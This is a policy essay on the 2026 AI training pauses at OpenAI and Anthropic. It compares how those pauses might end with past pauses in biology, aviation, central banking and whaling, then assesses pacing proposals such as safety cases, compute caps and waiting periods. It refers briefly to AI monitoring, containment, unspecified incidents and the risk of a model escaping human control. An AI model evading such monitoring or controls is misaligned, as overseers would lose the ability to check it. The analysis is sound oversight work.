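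In August the administration briefed some companies on a framework for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out, and that the framework relied on an undefined idea of sufficient national risk. This fits Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint about unspecified criteria.

In this case a regulator made the decision, and it didn't have the developer's financial interest in saying yes. Its criteria were still no clearer than the companies'. Moving the decision from a developer to a regulator may reduce bias, but developers and the public will get a predictable test only if the regulator is also required to publish one.

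### What the pauses cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but gave no total. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). The percentage varies a lot between workloads and excludes computing that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

Anthropic's disclosures are mostly about staff and time. Nolan reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety projects. If 100 people spend six weeks on those projects, that is about 11.5 person-years of work, and the transfer may last longer.

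Lost time may be the biggest drawback of a pause. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead if rivals kept training. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

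Few of these costs help in choosing between a rule and a standard. OpenAI would pay for the same monitoring whether a rule or a panel required it, so the 20% cancels out of the break-even calculation. Neither company disclosed what its tests cost to write or apply.

The figures are more useful for estimating the cost of a false hold and the pressure that builds during one. Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar share offerings when they paused in the summer. Partial pauses probably limited the pressure, since OpenAI could continue smaller runs and any workload that met its controls. If a treaty halted everything at once, a month's delay would cost each developer much more, though they would have less reason to fear a rival catching up.

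### How many decisions there were

The table lists the halts to training and related research in the order in which they began, as far as the dates are known.

| Work that stopped | Length | Condition for restarting | When the company chose the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models with code or internet tools on research computers | Varied, with some still halted on August 18 | Each workload meets new security controls | During the halt |
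| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | During the halt |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | More evidence of alignment | During the halt |
| Anthropic: unreleased models | Several weeks | None reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI: most capable models, after September 20 | About four weeks | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | Within a week of the incident |
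| Anthropic: next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Higher standard of alignment and security | When it decided on the delay |

Between late July and late October, OpenAI decided to resume training three times and Anthropic once, if all of the workload reviews after July count as a single decision. Anthropic has another decision to make in January. OpenAI's largest run required a further decision, unless the October restart covered it. Counting each workload separately would give a much higher number, but reviewers presumably considered the same questions for many of them.

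A company makes the decision to end a pause more than once. OpenAI made three decisions in about three months, which equals the break-even number in the earlier invented example. At that pace, it would make twelve a year. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses certain new models in its research, so shorter and more routine holds may become common.

OpenAI changed its test during 2026. Its August controls lasted only about a month before the September incident exposed a gap, and it introduced new ones when it restarted training in October. At twelve decisions a year, a version that lasts one month is used about once. If each new version cost OpenAI the full $20 million, a rule would never pay for itself.

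The rule looks better if revisions are cheap. If each revision costs $3 million, as in the earlier example of a cap raised in five stages, the rule and the standard cost the same after five decisions, and the rule is cheaper after that. At OpenAI's pace, five decisions would take about five months. Its security controls seem to be a test that can be revised cheaply, since most of the isolation and monitoring carries over from one version to the next.

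Four decisions are far too few to show how often companies restart too soon. If one of the four was a false restart, the estimated rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 81%. The companies also reported the incidents themselves and may have missed some.

The number of times companies decide to resume training has little bearing on a treaty that halts all frontier training, because the body that lifts such a halt might still decide only once. But that body could use what companies learn from their own pauses. By the time states need a test for lifting the halt, developers might have revised their containment rules a dozen times, which would make that part of the test easier to write and trust. The 2026 pauses have produced much less about alignment that a treaty could use.

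### Predictable and verifiable pacing

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent incidents and should use the extra time to build them.

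Predictability and verifiability are different. A company could announce that it will resume training when a secret internal score falls below 20%, which would be predictable but impossible for outsiders to check. Inspectors who sat in on every meeting of a panel applying a vague standard could confirm that the panel had followed its procedure, but developers would still have trouble predicting its decisions.

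Anyone can understand OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier training, and an inspector with access to the network could check compliance. OpenAI's "more evidence of alignment" and Anthropic's "higher standard" are hard to understand and check because nobody outside the companies knows what would satisfy them.

Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants other developers to do the same. Such evaluators could verify a restart without making a company's secrets public, but they would need to know what the company had promised. Anthropic still has several weeks to write down what its higher standard requires, and its evaluators could then check the result before pretraining begins in January.

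## How pauses in other fields were ended

The AI pauses of 2026 were short, and most of the decisions to end them are too recent to judge. Biologists, aviation regulators, central bankers and whaling nations have also stopped or delayed something and then needed a test for going ahead. Most did so long enough ago that we can see what happened next. They rarely recorded what their tests cost to write, so drafting time has to serve as a rough guide.

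### Recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments and called for an international meeting on the hazards. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, on February 24–27, 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*).

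Nobody at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA could measure the danger of the experiments. The participants agreed on two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out: experimenters should plan for containment when they design an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. These principles alone are a standard, but the participants also sorted experiments into classes and recommended a level of containment for each, which is much closer to a rule. The organisers published the result in June 1975 as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They accepted that estimates of risk would be intuitive at first and improve with knowledge, as *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains.

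The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks, and levels of biological containment, which used weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A researcher could look up the kind of DNA involved to find the required precautions. They still prohibited a few kinds of experiment. The guidelines came 23 months after the moratorium began and 16 months after Asilomar.

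NIH first relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and did so several more times over the next few years, as experience showed no sign of the harm people had feared. The first version was therefore probably too strict, and it held up some safe experiments. The revisions took fairly little work because NIH could keep the classes and move experiments between them.

Scientists ended the moratorium only once, but every laboratory then used the test for every new experiment. Having a panel judge "adequate containment" afresh each time would have been much slower, so the usual cost analysis strongly favors a rule here. New evidence mostly pointed to lower risk, so an outdated rule wasted effort without endangering anyone. An outdated test for AI could easily be too lax.

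Countries didn't have to agree on a single set of rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European scientific advisers compared the American guidelines with a British system in 1976 and left each country to choose between them. A separate European committee recommended the British system that autumn. Having two sets of rules did no obvious harm, because both were cautious.

### Gain-of-function research

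The US government paused funding for gain-of-function research before it had a test for when to resume. The US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) describes such studies as "research that improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease". Scientists do this research partly to learn which viruses might cause a pandemic. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that two groups had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium on research with that virus.

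On October 17, 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH told applicants in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) that officials would use the time to weigh the benefits and risks. The pause was to end when the government adopted a policy on such research, which it originally expected to do in 2015, according to Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now*.

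Researchers could do nothing to meet this condition themselves. It also set no minimum level of safety, because even a lax policy would have ended the pause. OpenAI's promise to halt until it had "specified" its safeguards has the same weakness.

The government adopted its policy in December 2017, 38 months after the pause began. If it had finished by the end of 2015, the pause would have lasted at most about 14 months. Under the new framework, health department reviewers had to judge individual projects against eight broad criteria, such as whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work equally well, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. This is a standard, and the cost analysis supports that choice because only a handful of projects went through the review in the following years and they differed a good deal.

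It is hard to know whether the framework worked. The small number of reviews might mean that little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that funding agencies referred too few projects. An escape might also go unrecognised, or people might never agree on where an outbreak came from.

A broader policy was due to replace the framework in May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write another policy. That deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. The government began both pauses with a promise to write the test later, and writing it had taken a long time in the first pause.

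### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lifted its grounding order on November 18, 2020. This was the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020).

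The FAA first had to decide whether Boeing's changes made the design safe. The airworthiness requirements were long established, but applying them to this aircraft took a 20-month investigation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* lists the seven safety issues the FAA identified, six in the design and one in maintenance. The FAA concluded that Boeing's changes "effectively mitigate" these issues.

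The agency then set a checklist for each aircraft. According to an FAA notice (2020), the required work included rerouting wiring, testing the sensor system and making a flight to show that the aircraft was ready. Lifting the order did not return the aircraft to service at once, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). Each US airline also needed approval for its revised pilot training. For aircraft built during the grounding, the agency kept the power to issue certificates itself and planned to inspect each of those aircraft in person, according to an FAA timeline (2020).

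The regulator did the expensive analysis once and applied the result to several hundred aircraft. Kaplow expects precedent to save money in the same way, and here the regulator also wrote the precedent down as a rule. Most of the facts it needed did not change while it worked. The grounded aircraft stayed the same, and investigators had wreckage and flight recordings to explain what had gone wrong.

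The fixes appear to have corrected the fault behind the 737 MAX crashes. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody died. A review of one design fault can't be expected to find every later manufacturing mistake, but the incident shows that fixing the cause of one accident can leave other dangers unaddressed.

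### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

A few years after the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were both holding interest rates close to zero. To assure households and businesses that rates would stay low for a while, each published a numerical threshold. No activity had stopped, but the problem resembled ending a pause because each bank had to say in advance what would make it consider a change.

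In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep interest rates where they were at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and people's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. In August 2013 the Bank of England made a similar promise with an unemployment threshold of 7%. Any of three "knockouts" would end the promise early: a forecast that inflation would probably be 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, a loss of public confidence in the inflation target, or a serious threat to financial stability.

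Both banks put some work into choosing the number. The Minneapolis Fed recounts that Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed proposed a threshold in September 2011, so the idea took 15 months to become policy. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* describe how staff used an economic model to simulate the effects of different thresholds. The Bank of England was faster. The government asked for an assessment in its March 2013 Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor's response to the Monetary Policy Committee's assessment*, and the bank delivered it in August.

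The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) gives the reasons for using unemployment. The unemployment rate is directly related to how much spare capacity the economy has, it is less volatile than some alternatives, statisticians rarely revise it by much, and the public understands it. The Bank also knew that no single number could describe the economy. It therefore called 7% unemployment a "threshold" and not a "trigger", meaning that the committee would reassess everything at that point but was not committed to raising rates.

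The forecasts of when unemployment would reach these levels were badly wrong.

| | Bank of England (7%) | Federal Reserve (6.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2013 | December 2012 |
| Forecast date for reaching it | Around summer 2016 | Not before mid-2015 |
| Date reached | February 2014 | April 2014 |
| How early | More than two years | At least a year |
| Replaced by broader guidance | February 2014, to apply once unemployment reached 7% | March 2014 |
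| First rise in rates | November 2017 | December 2015 |

The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) put the chance of unemployment reaching 7% before the end of its forecast period, the third quarter of 2016, as equal to the chance of it doing so afterwards. By November the bank had brought its expected date forward by 18 months, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. Outside forecasters also expected the fall too late. In January 2014 the Bank of England (2014) noted that respondents to a Reuters survey expected unemployment to reach the threshold in February 2015. It did so in February 2014, a year earlier.

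The American forecast was also wrong, but by less. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the committee did not expect to reach its threshold before mid-2015, as quoted in IVN's *Ben Bernanke Outlines Fed Policy for 2013* (2012). The Federal Reserve's (2012) projections at the time put unemployment at 6.8–7.3% in 2014 and 6.0–6.6% in 2015. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014) reported 6.3% for April 2014, already within the range projected for 2015.

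In Britain, the main surprise was that employers hired many people without a matching rise in output per worker. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) recorded almost half a million more people in work since the previous August. Unemployment fell quickly, but the committee thought that considerable spare capacity remained, partly because many people with jobs wanted longer hours. Unemployment had fallen much faster than the spare capacity it was supposed to measure, and an AI benchmark can similarly move much faster than what it is supposed to measure.

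The Bank of England therefore published broader guidance as unemployment approached 7%, and its *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) confirmed that the old promise no longer applied. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, still slightly above its threshold, the Federal Reserve (2014) replaced the threshold with an assessment of "a wide range of information". In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), Janet Yellen, the new chair, said that the committee had never considered unemployment a sufficient measure of the labour market. When unemployment was high enough, she said, the committee could be sure that the economy was far from full employment, but closer to its goal it needed to look at much more.

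One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the change because he thought the new guidance weakened the bank's commitment to its inflation target, which is the usual worry about time inconsistency.

Neither bank raised rates soon after unemployment passed its threshold. The Federal Reserve (2015) waited 20 months. The Bank of England waited 45 months, and cut its rate from 0.5% to 0.25% during that time, in August 2016. Its November 2017 rise only reversed that cut, and the rate did not go above 0.5% until August 2018 (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Committee voted unanimously to raise Bank Rate to 0.75%*, 2018). If 7% had been an automatic trigger, the Bank of England would have raised rates more than three years before its committee thought the economy was ready.

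The bad forecasts did little damage because the thresholds were only minimum conditions. Amador and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for savers. In an AI pause, a low score on a cyberattack test could allow a developer to ask for a hearing without entitling it to a restart. It would be more dangerous to copy the knockouts, which let the central banks abandon their promise early if conditions changed. In an AI pause, such a clause could become a way to restart without passing the test.

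Publishing a numerical threshold made sense given how often it could be used. The Federal Reserve's threshold covered nine scheduled meetings and the Bank of England's covered about half a dozen monthly votes, but far more borrowers and investors could use the thresholds to plan. However, the Bank of England's threshold lasted only about six months, roughly as long as the hacking challenges in OpenAI's tests stayed informative in 2025. A rule that takes five months to write and lasts six months is worth writing only if many people rely on it during that time.

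### The commercial whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, a treaty body, has a finished rule that it has never used to end its moratorium. In 1972 it resisted a ten-year moratorium because it preferred to manage each species and stock separately. By 1982 that approach had run into problems, and nobody was sure how many whales were left. The 37 members present voted by a three-quarters majority to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1986 season, according to the editorial *Whither Whaling?*.

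The International Whaling Commission's 1982 decision to set catch limits at zero included a deadline for review. According to a 1994 press release from the commission, it was to assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits by 1990 at the latest. The commission was obliged to reconsider the zero limits, but they would remain in force until members agreed on something else.

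Scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a way to calculate safe catches of whales. It calculates a catch limit from estimates of current whale numbers and records of past catches, and the limit is lower when the estimates are more uncertain. The scientists tested the procedure on whale populations simulated over a hundred years, including cases where its input data were wrong. It is an unusually good example of a numerical rule designed for poor evidence.

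The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but did not use it. In a resolution, the International Whaling Commission (1994) reaffirmed that the procedure should not be used until every part of a wider management scheme was in the treaty's rules, and confirmed that nothing in the resolution authorised whaling contrary to the moratorium. The wider scheme had to include inspectors and observers who could make sure that whalers kept to the limits. This was a reasonable requirement, since a catch limit does little if nobody counts the catch. But members were still negotiating a draft of the inspection rules around 2000 (International Whaling Commission, 2000), and the talks broke down a few years later.

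Agreement was difficult because members disagreed about more than the number of whales. In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita 2013), a Japanese fisheries expert insists that whales are not endangered and calls the moratorium contradictory. Many other members oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are, and no calculation of safe catches could settle that disagreement. The voting rule also favoured the status quo. Lifting the moratorium would take the same three-quarters majority as imposing it, so if 37 members voted, ten could block a change.

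Whether the whaling moratorium is a false hold depends on what it was for. If it was meant only to keep whale stocks healthy, it has probably lasted decades too long for some minke whale populations, but a government that considers whaling cruel would not see it as a mistake. States could similarly disagree about whether an AI pause had lasted too long if some joined it to gain time for safety research and others because they never wanted superintelligence.

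Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the International Whaling Commission's moratorium. The commission acknowledged in the 1990s that Norway had formally objected to the ban and set its own catch limits. Norway has used a version of the commission's procedure to set those limits. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The moratorium therefore remains in place but does not bind some of the states it was most meant to restrain.

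Writing the procedure in advance made sense on cost grounds, because the commission expected to recalculate limits for many stocks over many years. The procedure proved very expensive only because the commission never used it. The usual break-even calculation assumes that a test will be applied once it is written, so drafters should lower their expected number of uses if members haven't agreed that passing the test would be enough to end the pause.

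### Frequency, drafting time and form

The cost model predicts fairly well whether people chose a rule or a standard. The table gives the time from the start of each pause to the test that ended it, except for the central banks and whaling, where it gives the time spent developing the number or procedure.

| Case | Uses of the test | Was the evidence changing? | Form | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
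| Recombinant DNA | Every new experiment | Yes, mostly towards lower risk | Rule | 23 months |
| Gain-of-function | A handful of projects | Yes, but people disputed what it meant | Standard | 38 months |
| 737 MAX | One design, then every aircraft | Little, once investigators knew the faults | Standard, then rule | 20 months |
| Unemployment thresholds | Six to nine votes, plus many private decisions | Yes, faster than forecast | Rule as a minimum, then standard | 5 and 15 months |
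| Whaling | None by the commission | Yes, slowly | Rule | Over 8 years |

Tests for ending a pause became rules if they were used often, while the one that was rarely used stayed a standard. The exception is whaling, where the test became a rule but was not used often, though its drafters had expected it to be.

Drafting times fit the model less well. The invented example used earlier made a standard ten times cheaper to write than a rule. But the US government took 38 months to agree on eight broad criteria for gain-of-function research, while the Bank of England chose a number in under five. A small committee with one employer can agree on a number quickly, whereas agencies and scientists with opposing views may argue over a general phrase for years. This fits Diver's point about large and divided groups, but not the further assumption that vague wording avoids the difficulty. (Elapsed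 time is a crude measure, of course, since a document can spend months on somebody's desk.)

If a treaty body would need three years to agree on either a rule or a standard, choosing a standard could save little money. In the example, drafting a standard might cost closer to $15 million than $2 million. If drafting a rule cost $20 million and application costs stayed the same, the break-even number would then fall from 3 decisions to less than 1.

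### How these cases differ from AI

Several of these decisions were easy to correct. A central bank that raises rates too soon can cut them at its next meeting, and the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX again after another accident, which would have killed hundreds of people. When mistakes can be corrected and their harm is limited, a regulator can reasonably accept a risk of error far above the 0.1% that might be appropriate for restarting AI development if a mistake could kill billions.

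Gain-of-function research is the closest match to AI in the scale of possible harm, since nobody can take back a virus once it has spread around the world. Ten years of experience have produced very little evidence about the test's accuracy, less than in any of the other cases, because there have been so few reviews and there is no agreed way to count the dangerous projects that got through.

Boeing also had a tested design to return to. Earlier versions of the 737 had flown for decades, engineers understood how the aircraft should behave, and test pilots could try out the changes before any passengers boarded. AI developers have similarly tested methods for parts of containment, such as cutting a training cluster off from the internet, but not for alignment, because nobody has built a superhuman system, watched it behave safely for decades and written down how it works. A directive like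 the FAA's could therefore cover network isolation quite well but would leave out much of what people worry about.

Rivalry between states would be a larger problem for AI than it was in most of these cases. An airline gains little by flying a jet that its passengers consider unsafe, and one central bank doesn't lose a race because another raises rates later. The pause on gain-of-function research had some leakage because foreign laboratories could continue with other money, and Popular Science noted that researchers outside the United States had already done some of the best-known studies. States openly defected from the whaling pause, even though they stood to gain only whale meat. The leading AI states would have far more to gain from defecting, although they would also have more to fear from an accident.

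### What five cases can't show

Percentages calculated from these histories would be misleading, because people who study pauses tend to pick cases with a clear beginning, a published test and a known ending. Moratoriums that researchers quietly ignored, or that lapsed without a decision, leave fewer documents and are rarely included. The 737 MAX is also famous partly because its grounding was so unusual.

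Five cases would be too few to estimate rates precisely, even if they were a random sample. Two of the five pauses, those on gain-of-function research and whaling, clearly overran a date that the deciders had set themselves. That is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. If someone counted no disastrous restarts among the five, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, so the count couldn't show whether a restart meets a threshold of 0.1%.

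A single case can still show that something is possible. Before settling on a score for ending an AI pause, drafters could ask what would happen if every developer reached it two years earlier than forecast, as happened with the Bank of England's unemployment threshold. They could also ask the states involved whether any of them would continue the pause after a developer had reached the score.

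## Current proposals for fixed limits and for case-by-case safety arguments

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on "pacing" AI development, which means deliberately controlling its speed. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. By November, the debate was mostly about how to pace development. Some people want limits fixed in advance, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use for research. Others want auditors or officials to judge each model on the evidence that it is safe.

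Most of these proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. But a limit that holds a model back until it meets some condition is a small pause, and the condition is a test for ending that pause.

### Westover's case against safety cases

Under safety-case-based pacing, before a company deploys a model, it has to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) argues against relying on this standard yet in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The essay appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and has proposed several of the fixed alternatives.

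Westover's main reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have no agreed principles for judging a confusing argument, while companies pressed them to approve the model. Westover expects dangerous development to continue with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also hold models back for too long, in which case an adversary might build powerful AI first and people would wait longer for the benefits.

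A panel that often approves unsafe models can still allow fewer false restarts than a fixed delay, at least at first. Suppose 10% of requests concern unsafe models and the panel wrongly grants half of those. Five in every hundred requests then lead to a false restart. If everyone instead waited a year and then restarted, and safety research cut the risk by 10% in that time, nine in every hundred restarts would be false. But if developers can reapply, about 94% of the unsafe models would be approved within four independent hearings. That is about 9.4 in every hundred models, slightly worse than the one-year delay. Westover's argument is therefore strongest if developers can keep applying, or if an approval makes everyone less careful afterwards.

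Westover would object to relying on auditors even if they never misjudged a deployment. A test of deployments doesn't cover theft, and a company with poor security can have its algorithms stolen without deploying anything dangerous. A company that stops only at the edge of danger also has no margin for error if stopping takes longer than expected. Finally, other companies and governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows them that the company is serious.

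Westover thinks the ideal arrangement would be a competent team deciding holistically, at every moment, how much AI research to allow and of what kind, but that this "isn't feasible to agree on or legislate". Westover therefore wants crude fixed limits as a stopgap while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Governments would then rely more on judgment.

Schuett and colleagues recommended the opposite order, with principles first and rules later. They meant detailed safety rules, which nobody can write well until the field matures. Westover's rules need no theory of safety, since an official can check a model's age without understanding the model. The disagreement is mostly about whether regulators can judge a company's practices competently before the field matures, as Schuett and colleagues hope, or would mostly approve whatever companies submit.

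### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have advanced faster than their safety and security. Amodei's proposed US law has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI improves AI, and pacing of frontier development in general. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

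The government could then stop any release, internal use or training that posed an unacceptable risk, under "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June, the Commerce Department forced Amodei's company to withdraw two models without such a process. With a defined process, a developer would know who decides, how long the decision takes and how to appeal. But the amount of risk that is unacceptable would remain undefined, so the test would still be a standard.

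Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so young. Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The best argument for judging evidence case by case is that fixed limits treat careful and careless companies alike. A company that switched to a safer but less efficient way of building AI would be allowed to do more under a limit on risk, but not under a cap on research computing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on risk as probably the ideal regime. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and companies could advance when they had a strong safety case. Companies would also have a reason to agree among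 themselves on safer methods.

Their example of such a limit is an existential risk of less than 1% per month for each company. A company that stayed just under this limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%. They concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable than the others to a malicious or incompetent government.

Case-by-case judgment is expensive to apply properly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn from testing the models alone. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. A regulator would have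 to keep skilled people in every frontier company while it builds models, which costs far more than holding occasional hearings.

Amodei would also keep liability as a second standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law, and strongly agrees. Liability would give a developer that had met a fixed limit some reason to do more than the minimum. It would not help after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue, and Amodei thinks it isn't enough on its own.

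### Caps on research compute

AI companies use their computing power, or compute, partly to serve customers and partly to develop better models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping model development at 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company currently devotes 64% of its compute to making its models more capable and 4% to other research, including safety. The cap would push the excess compute towards serving customers and safety work.

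To show that it is within the cap, the company logs every job on its computers, converts its use of different kinds of chip into a common unit and classifies each job by whether it improves capabilities. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities. An independent auditor verifies the result.

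Classifying the work is the hard part. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they acknowledge that this definition has many edge cases. For example, someone has to decide whether a project to make models follow instructions more reliably is safety research or product improvement. Although the cap is a rule, each company would have to apply a standard thousands of times to calculate its percentage.

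Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure could rent computers elsewhere or misclassify jobs. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's compute, a company that reports using 15%, the cap, might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

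Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the need to classify research as safety or capabilities work. A company would have to spend at least 25% of its compute on safety work and, with limited exceptions, publish all the code and results from it. Few companies would label valuable capabilities research as safety work if their competitors could read it. An auditor could then focus mostly on whether the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

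A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. In the example, lowering research's share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of a little over four. If the company's total compute then doubled every year, its research compute would return to the old level in just over two years. Westover's version avoids this by limiting spending to either 10% of what the company spent on compute at the end of 2026 or zero.

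### Waiting periods

The other main fixed limit is a delay before a company may use a new model to do AI research. Amodei proposes an initial delay of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Westover suggests six months, and Lifland and colleagues suggest nine. Westover also mentions a freeze, under which companies could never use models made after January 2026 for AI research. Each proposal is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same.

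The post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how such a rule might work. During training, a developer would save copies of its model, called checkpoints, and send an auditor a hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint of the exact numbers that make up the checkpoint. For a fixed number of days afterward, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a specific checkpoint, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

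This rule is very easy to apply, since anyone can compare a fingerprint and count days. Deciding which models it covers takes more work. The proposal covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. That prevents a developer from avoiding the wait through many small improvements, but someone must still judge what "substantially" means. Amodei's version has the same difficulty, because it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities".

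Elapsed time is also no evidence of whether a model is safe. Every model eventually satisfies a waiting period, so if the odds of safety were 9 to 1 before the wait, they are still 9 to 1 afterwards unless somebody has learned something. A waiting period reduces false restarts only if people use the time to test the model or improve the safeguards, and if a bad result can keep the model out of use.

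The length of a fixed limit can at least reflect how long testing takes. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is half as long, while Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be two to three times as long and leave some time to fix what the tests found.

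A waiting period doesn't go out of date the way a benchmark does, although 60 days may become a less meaningful delay as models get faster at research. Amodei's plan addresses this by letting an agency extend the period. The plan also resembles the rule Amador and colleagues recommend for people tempted to save too little, which sets a fixed minimum and leaves them free to save more.

### How much delay the limits might buy

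The AI Futures Project has forecast the effect of several limits with its model of AI progress. The model's milestones include an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and a later AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do most of the research on their successors.

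| Limit | Main assumptions | Forecast delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Stays in force throughout the rapid phase of progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, for the same two milestones |
| 6-week delay in pretraining | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
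| 15% cap on research compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The first three forecasts are medians from Lifland, who stresses that they are highly uncertain. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the 60–90-day wait would cover every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

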